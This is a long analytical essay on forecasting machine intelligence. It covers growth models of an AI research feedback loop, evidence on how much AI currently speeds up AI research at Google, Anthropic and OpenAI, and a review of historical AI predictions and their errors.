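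Chalmers has an answer to the last point: his argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that improves the means of producing more of that ability, and a link between it and the other abilities people care about. Intelligence doesn't have to be a single quantity. But this does not answer Thorstad's complaint about relying on one case, which seems right.

Thorstad also asks what is supposed to be growing. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, a factor of 33 million, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing brought at best linear gains in performance. Chalmers had already conceded that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

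Chalmers also mentioned that the process might start with a machine well below the human level overall but good enough at design to improve itself, though he thought it unclear whether such machines could exist. This possibility matters more for forecasting. A modern example would be a system that could do all the work of AI research but not yet many other kinds of intellectual work. It would exist before machine intelligence in the full sense, so a forecaster would count it as assistance, however fast the progress it brought.

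### A model of the loop

Instead of measuring intelligence, one can measure software efficiency, A, which is how much a given amount of computing achieves. A model associated with the economist Charles Jones relates its growth to research effort, L:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × L^c

The constant b measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. If b were zero, a fixed team would improve software by the same percentage every year. If b is 0.5, the team's growth rate falls by 29 per cent each time A doubles, because 2^−0.5 is 0.71. The constant c measures how strongly the growth rate responds to research effort. It is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If c is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 52 per cent.

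Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L doubles whenever A doubles. Extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^c and harder ideas divide it by 2^b. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(b−c) times as long as the one before:

- with c = 0.6 and b = 0.5, 2^−0.1 ≈ 0.93
- with c = 0.6 and b = 0.75, 2^0.15 ≈ 1.11

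So progress speeds up only if c/b, which measures the returns to research, is greater than 1. A feedback loop alone is not enough, which is why Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* examines the general conditions under which such loops lead to accelerating growth.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and c is 0.6. The last row shows a human team of fixed size for comparison.

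| Who does the research | b | Each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 0.5 | 0.93 | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
| AI systems | 0.6 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| AI systems | 0.75 | 1.11 | 8.3 years | 32 years |
| Fixed human team | 0.5 | 1.41 | 37 years | 1,200 years |

In the first row the doublings get shorter so quickly that A becomes infinite after seven and a half years. Nothing real can do that, so the model must stop applying before then. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that fitted the past growth of world population and implied an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed instead. A ratio above 1 is therefore a reason to expect faster progress for a while, but the model doesn't specify how long. For this reason, Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the limits of software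 separately in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

Full automation would also increase research effort at the start, so the ratio alone does not determine the pace of progress. Forethought, a research organisation, expects companies to be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than they have leading human ones. If effort suddenly rose 100-fold, the pace would rise by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16. Even with b at 0.75, where every doubling takes longer than the last, the pace would not fall back to its old level until software had become 100 million times as efficient. The low-returns case could therefore still bring very rapid change, if software can improve that far and nothing else slows the work.

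All this assumes that research effort grows in step with software efficiency. Readers challenged this assumption in an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, in which Tom Davidson and a co-author defend the explosion hypothesis against recent philosophical criticism. One reader objected that a second researcher brings different training and ideas, while a second copy of an AI system does not. A company staffed by copies of one engineer would have all her blind spots. The co-author replied that the copies could retrain and specialise, whereas a company has to accept less talented people as it hires more.

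The disagreement is easy to put into the model. If research effort rises only as the square root of A, the exponent c counts for half as much. With c still at 0.6 and b still at 0.5, each doubling would then take 1.15 times as long as the last instead of 0.93 times, so the loop would slow down.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Thorstad's strongest objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one in the 2000s. He also cites a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen from 1971 to 2014. The industry kept pace with Moore's law only by greatly increasing its research effort.

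These figures show that b is greater than zero, but the loop slows down only if b is greater than c. While people do the research and both quantities grow steadily, the returns can be estimated by dividing the growth of the technology by the growth of the effort. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteen-fold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings:

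c/b ≈ 21.5 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 5

One of the best-known cases of declining research productivity has returns well above 1. It didn't lead to an explosion because the extra researchers were people, whose number did not rise in proportion to the transistors on a chip. Thorstad's evidence is sound, but it supports his conclusion less strongly than it seems to. He is right that the difficulty of finding new ideas compounds over many generations of machines, but in the model the supply of machine researchers compounds too.

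Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, estimates that software efficiency for language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between Epoch AI's rate for training and a faster one for running costs. At that rate, the same division puts c/b, the returns for AI software, above 1 if research effort less than quadrupled each year. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, measuring effort mainly by the number of researchers.

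There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. *Rebooting the Singularity* estimated 1.51 for linear programming, a branch of optimisation, but a reader who checked the original table took the median to be 1.08. A co-author acknowledged errors and said the figure was meant to come from a simpler estimation method. The corrected 90 per cent interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42, so the data allow either acceleration or slowing. The estimates are also not independent. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that it and the earlier Forethought analysis both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

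*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* acknowledges that earlier estimates put substantial probability on returns above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but argues that those estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models. The wider history of algorithms is also mixed. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of algorithms for large problems, in which close to half of the families had become practically no more efficient over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. Language models have so far improved like the fast group, but that does not guarantee many more doublings.

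### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's other main objection is that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 per cent of the work instantaneous. The other 20 days remain, so the project goes only five times faster:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5

If AI does its share ten times faster rather than instantly, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days and the gain is 3.6 times. If people also need ten days to check the machine's work, the project takes 38 days and the gain is 2.6 times.

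| Share of the work that becomes instantaneous | Greatest possible gain in speed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If a fifth of the work always takes the same time, progress cannot accelerate without limit, whatever the returns to research, so this is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that machines will help, because a fivefold gain, if it came at once, would cut fifteen years of remaining work to three. The table also shows why the effects of early automation may be a poor guide to those of later automation. Going from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the maximum speed, as the first 50 per cent did.

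Researchers can change their methods, which the arithmetic treats as fixed. When analysis takes almost no time or money, they can run fewer experiments and analyse each one more thoroughly. But some slow steps, such as building a chip factory, may have no substitute. Eth and Davidson avoid this difficulty by asking what software improvements alone could achieve on existing chips.

Training time remains a problem even then. If a new model takes three months to train, nobody can use it for research until the three months are over. A developer who doubles software efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time, but can't also use that gain to train a better model. So some of each improvement would go towards keeping the loop fast, and ability would rise more slowly than software efficiency.

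### Whether computing for experiments blocks the loop

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A company with a million automated researchers and a fixed stock of chips might have a long queue of experiments. The effect depends on whether more thought can replace experiments, and on whether better software makes the experiments cheaper. With b at 0.5 and c at 0.6, the model gives:

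| Assumption | Each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|
| More researchers are enough, without more experiments | 0.93 |
| Researchers and experiments matter equally, and experiments get cheaper as software improves | 0.93 |
| Researchers and experiments matter equally, and experiments get no cheaper | 1.15 |
| The number of experiments alone sets the pace, and it is fixed | 1.41 |

In the second and third rows, effort is the square root of the number of researchers times the number of experiments.

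In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI companies to try to measure how far research labour can replace computing. They fitted two versions of a standard economic formula and got opposite answers. In the first, labour and computing could replace each other fairly easily, so a fixed supply of computing would not block the loop in which machines help design better machines. The second allowed for the growing size of frontier models, on the assumption that useful experiments have to grow with them. In that version research needed both, and a shortage of computing would hold back even a very large number of researchers.

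Eth and Davidson reply to this kind of objection by arguing that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past and could continue to do so. This supports the second row of the table, as long as experiments can stay the same size while models improve. If an idea has to be tested at close to full scale, a more efficient method lets the company train a larger model with the same chips, but not run more full-scale tests.

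Settings tuned on small models often carry over to large ones, but a small test would understate an improvement that, like the transformer, helps more at larger scale. With a fixed amount of hardware, automated researchers could probably speed up tuning a great deal, but they might speed up the search for new designs much less.

These cases are hard to separate using historical data, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing grew together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for targeted experiments. A company could, for instance, give similar research teams different amounts of computing and compare how much each improved a model. If teams with a tenth of the computing made nearly as much progress, a shortage of chips would be a weak reason to expect the loop to stall.

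## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

Engineers have used computers to design other computers since the 1960s, so the strength of this feedback loop so far is partly documented. The oldest evidence comes from hardware.

### Chips and code

In 1961 C. Y. Lee of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a procedure for routing a wire between two points on a crowded board. A program writes 1 in every free square next to the start, 2 in every free square next to those, and so on until it reaches the other end. If a route exists, following the numbers back down gives a shortest one. Later programs automated more and more of the layout, some using simulated annealing.

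Intel's engineers drew the 2,300 transistors of the company's first microprocessor by hand around 1970. An H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, far too many to lay out without design software. But past growth in price-performance already includes whatever design software has contributed. A forecaster who projects that growth and then adds more for automated design counts the software's contribution twice, unless that contribution is increasing.

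In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a program that learned, by practising on earlier chips, where to place the large memory blocks on a new one. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that engineers took months to produce. Two years later, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that simulated annealing and a commercial program often did better. Google's researchers replied that the critics had skipped the practice on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped the training too soon.

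The reply is partly fair, because the method was designed to learn from practice. But Google had trained the program on its own unpublished designs, so outsiders couldn't repeat that step. Google kept using the program, and reported that for the Trillium chip the program laid out 25 blocks with wires 6.2 per cent shorter than in its engineers' layouts. That is a useful gain, but layout is only one stage of a chip project that takes years.

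AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works mainly on software. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for new proposals. One result, a scheduling rule for Google's data centres, recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing worldwide. Another made a routine used in training the Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut their training time by 1 per cent. The routine must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time. Google measured both savings in production, which makes them better evidence than most benchmark scores, but they are small. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1 per cent saving equals about three days' progress.

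### Programmers with and without AI

AI's contribution to ordinary programming is harder to measure, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with sixteen experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and for each task METR decided at random whether they could use AI. With AI they took 19 per cent longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

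METR repeated the trial with newer tools. Developers from the first study now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. In February 2026 METR warned that these estimates were unreliable and probably understated the speedup. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the trial missed the tasks on which AI helped most.

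Records from companies avoid this problem but have no control group. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company before and after it imposed a "2x mandate" on its developers. AI came to write about 90 per cent of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and their number rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. People were therefore reviewing about 2.4 times as many changes as before, while the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold:

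3.1 × 32% ÷ 11% ≈ 9

The company merged AI-written changes at the same rate as others, though they took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging. It kept up with the volume by bypassing human reviewers, and the share of pull requests with automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. A threefold rise in changes therefore does not mean that three times as much work was checked, and some changes are worth much more than others.

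Open-source AI projects were using AI less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of its study of 224 organisations. The share of these that people reviewed was typically 8 percentage points lower than for other pull requests. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few heavy users may account for it.

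### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

AI companies can see much more of their own research than outsiders, but they also choose what to count and what to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging 8 times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this last figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

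Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut a class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, but Anthropic did not save four years of labor, because nobody had thought the job worth doing before.

The median respondent in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff said that the Mythos Preview model let them produce about 4 times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions and its own earlier finding that people are bad at answering such questions.

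Anthropic also gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run faster while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These results help compare models, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is. If a real training program already uses half of a chip's peak speed, no rewriting can make the same calculations run more than twice as fast on that chip.

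To test the separate skill of choosing what to do next, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of the previous November. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. The models were improving, but the 64 per cent figure depends a good deal on which moments Anthropic picked.

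In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1 per cent in March.) AI at least collaborated on over 90 per cent of the work and did none of it autonomously. Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records.

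OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in its research organisation worked. Running time is weak evidence of results, however, because a company can easily increase it by buying more computing power. A person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take people four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind these measures.

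### Tests on whole research questions

In Anthropic's best example of a complete project, agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

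In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions without a scoring rule. The questions came from two unpublished conference submissions, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting shifts in the data given to a model that works with tables. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra money for GPUs to write a paper on each question. The researchers who had written the original submissions graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both of which mean rejection.

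The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken GPU environments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Their judgement was much worse. They started with sensible ideas, close to those of the original researchers, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Its automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but it responded by adding caveats to its paper.

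Kirgis and colleagues point out that two papers are a very small sample and that the graders knew a machine had written the work. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results. Newer models may do better. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

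A more serious doubt is whether AI companies need much research of this kind. Anthropic argues that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents that can't write a good paper could still speed up progress a great deal. They would help least if overcoming the remaining obstacles to machine intelligence takes new ideas.

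### From a share of the code to the pace of progress

The share of code that AI writes, the speed of a single task and the pace of AI progress are separate quantities, and a large rise in one may come with only a small rise in another. Suppose a researcher spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code. If AI writes 80 per cent of that code but the researcher spends 4 hours instructing it and checking its work, the researcher saves 5.6 hours a week and is only 1.16 times as productive.

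Even a large gain for researchers is diluted before it reaches the pace of progress, because research also uses computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. They also use a standard result from economics: when a company spends its budget efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1 per cent. On these figures, researchers who become 4 times as productive raise total research effort by

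4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6 times

Research effort improves algorithms, which are only one source of progress. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and training compute fivefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and algorithms account for ln 3 ÷ ln 15, or 41 per cent, of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The table assumes that algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion to research effort, which is generous, and that training compute keeps growing as before.

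| Researchers' productivity | Research effort | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.07 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 times | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |

The first row uses an outside estimate from *My picture of the present in AI* that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast by the spring of 2026. This fits Todd's view in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. The second row uses the answer from Anthropic's March poll.

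### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The third row comes from the most direct evidence so far, a METR report of 5 November 2026. Anthropic had set a threshold at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, and it gave METR eleven weeks inside the company to examine the claim.

METR looked at scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's wider range for the change in pace as roughly 1.3 to 3. Staff who used the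 most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model, Mythos 5.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports, its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. The contribution of AI is then

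1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old pace

This is not far above the 1.5 in the table, so a claim of twelvefold productivity is compatible with a pace that has not quite doubled. It is also below Anthropic's threshold of 2, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include 2.

The report is stronger evidence than a staff survey, because test scores do not depend on what employees believe about themselves. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The scores cover tasks that are easy to measure, and AI agents are also most useful on those tasks. If METR chose October 2025 as the dividing line after seeing the scores, the bend will look somewhat sharper than it is.

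### Whether the loop sustains itself

A faster pace does not mean that the process can keep accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to keep speeding up progress in AI with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × rise in ECI from better algorithms

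They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. The third is about 6.5, the number of ECI points a model gains when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). So the second number must be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

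To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no help at the start and took the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll at face value:

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

That is about 9 per cent per point. The product of the three numbers is about 0.56, so the loop was not sustaining itself over this period. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it applies to researchers' own work rather than to all research effort, so the real product was probably lower.

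The first number is the weak point of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. If research effort still triples each year, these estimates change the result as follows.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Rise in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

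Under the highest estimate, a 9 per cent rise per point would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but no company has published the share of its research budget that such agents use.

The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI's contribution was rising. Reported productivity at Anthropic later doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If this meant that research effort doubled, it would pass the 15 per cent threshold as long as the two models were less than 4.5 points apart on the benchmark index (ln 2 ÷ 0.154). If researchers supply only a third of research effort, the models would have to be less than 1.5 points apart. Whether the feedback loop dies away or sustains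 itself therefore depends on a difference of a few index points, and neither staff estimates nor the index is accurate enough to show which is happening at Anthropic.

Watching the pace of progress may not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that a system can begin to amplify its own improvements before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be rapid without such amplification.

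Cunningham and colleagues add that the loop might sustain itself only for narrow abilities. AI that is good at tasks with quick, automatic checks could keep improving the algorithms for those tasks, while getting better much more slowly at work that is harder to judge. This is a real possibility, because agents already beat people at speeding up a training program but fail to write an acceptable paper. Machine intelligence in the full sense requires both kinds of ability, so a forecaster who extrapolates only from the first will expect it too soon.

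## Past forecasts and how the reasons combine

People have expected machine intelligence too soon ever since the field began. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that Simon still stood by this with three years to go. A computer first beat the champion in 1997, forty years after the prediction.

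Doubters also underestimated how long progress would take. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose draughts program had learned to beat him, insisted that people would always have to show machines what to do. Yet he expected that in about twenty years businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees, which took nearly sixty years.

The table lists eight dated forecasts and the ground that each mainly relied on.

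| Forecast | What would happen, and when | Main ground | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain, 1972–1988 | Fast electronics and deliberate selection | Missed, on any natural reading |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that set off an explosion in science, 1978 | Better programming and computers | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | Large artificial networks on cheap hardware | Missed |
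| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine, 1984–2004 | The succession of computer generations | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 and 1965 | Machines able to do any work that people do, 1980 or 1985 | Early success of problem-solving programs | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level ability in a supercomputer by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030 | Hardware, compared with the brain | First part missed, second open |
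| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Hardware, compared with the brain | Disputed |
| Cotra, 2020 | A transformative model, median 2050 | Hardware, spending and algorithms, compared with biology | Open |

Most of these forecasters set their dates by projecting the growth of computing or trusting their own sense of how the work was going. None used statistical mechanics or the theory of experimental design. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, divided computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and used this history to predict the future. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, quotes Good's 1970 date as "c. 1994 ± 10". Good's central date was 20 years away in 1958, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970, although by 1970 he was also forecasting a more capable machine.

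Moravec's forecast is the clearest test of the hardware argument. Supercomputers passed his estimate of the brain's speed by 2002, well ahead of his 2010 date, but human-level ability had not followed by then. Hardware improved as the trend predicted, but the premise that enough computing speed would lead to human-level ability failed, at least for the programs people knew how to write at the time.

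### When nobody can agree who was right

Whether some forecasts came true depends on how their terms are defined. By 1986 a program called R1 was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring computer orders. R1 was useful, and its date falls within Good's range. But it could only configure orders, whereas Good had in mind a brain that would soon take over the problems of science.

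Simon's forecast is harder to interpret. He published it in 1960 and again in a 1965 book, so people date its failure to either 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and in some kinds of face-to-face service. Simon may have meant that engineers could build a separate machine for any given job, rather than one machine that could do every job. The forecast failed even on that reading, because no machine in 1985 could drive across a town or translate a novel.

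The most quoted forecast of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

People may disagree about whether Kurzweil's prediction has come true. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil also has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor about his predicted date, and the rules require two-hour interviews. A machine could pass the first test and fail the second, and neither test requires it to do most of the work that people do.

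### Ninety-five predictions

Eight famous forecasts are a small and badly chosen sample. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for machines of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the middle of a range, the median answer of a survey, or the year to which a forecaster gave even odds.

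The predicted dates varied widely. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, report a standard deviation of 26 years, even excluding dates after 2100. The most common prediction was about twenty years ahead. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years after the forecast, as were 13 of the 33 not labelled as expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

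They also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded whether a prediction was based on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared as both experts and non-experts, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, appeared as an expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the criticism and noted that Grace could find the error because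 the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Among people working specifically on general machine intelligence, 54 per cent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups differ, though the numbers are small. The people most committed to the goal expected it soonest, which could reflect inside knowledge or the optimism that drew them to the work.

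The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks. A forecast made in 1985 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 27 years away, so a list of failures is bound to consist mostly of short forecasts. Repeatedly predicting success within "twenty years" is not always a sign of bias either. Someone who thinks the chance of success is 3.4 per cent in every year, and learns nothing new, should put even odds on success within twenty years, and should give the same forecast a decade later if success has not yet come.

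Another problem with the sample is that many of the forecasters knew each other. Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 individual forecasts in a later version came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one blogger's series of interviews. AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies AI forecasting, corrected the collection and compared it with surveys. The surveys gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, as one would expect if people who expect AI sooner are keener to say so publicly.

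In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would show adult human intelligence. Only 27 per cent said within 20 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. Armstrong's method would count all 67 as one prediction. The next year, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues polled specialists for *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), and also called machines "still remote" from human thought. Bold predictions by individuals are therefore a poor guide to what the field believed. A forecaster who discounts present opinion because "experts always said twenty years" is correcting for an error that many experts didn't make.

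The distinction between grind and insight is the part of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study that has held up best. Grind is work that more money and effort will reliably finish, and project managers can predict it fairly well. Insight is an idea nobody has had yet. John McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it could take five to 500 years. Predicting the date of machine intelligence from Moore's law means treating the whole task as grind. Armstrong and Sotala accept this only if the forecaster shows that no new insight is needed, which they found forecasters often failed to do.

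### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was one of two critics who argued early on that steady work would not be enough. His 1965 paper for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, described a pattern in which a program succeeds at something simple, its makers announce that the rest will follow, and then unexpected difficulties stop them. This mistake, later called the first-step fallacy, is like expecting to reach the moon by climbing taller and taller trees.

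Dreyfus thought that people recognise objects and understand sentences largely through unconscious, context-dependent processes that researchers could not write down as rules. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions astoundingly prescient. Muehlhauser, who had expected Dreyfus's paper to be weak, judged it largely correct for roughly the right reasons. The paper was less reliable on details, and a chess program from MIT beat Dreyfus in 1967.

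He was right if he meant only that the programs of the 1960s would not lead to machine intelligence by 1985. If he meant that digital computers could never do such things, he was wrong about much of it, since networks trained on examples now recognise objects and interpret ambiguous sentences without anyone having written the rules. Muehlhauser thinks he meant the narrower claim but worded it loosely.

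The fallacy still matters, but less for a long series of steps than for a first one. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, developers increased training compute more than a thousandfold, and the models kept gaining abilities. This makes the next step more likely to work too, but it does not show that further steps will lead to models that can do kinds of work nobody has been able to test.

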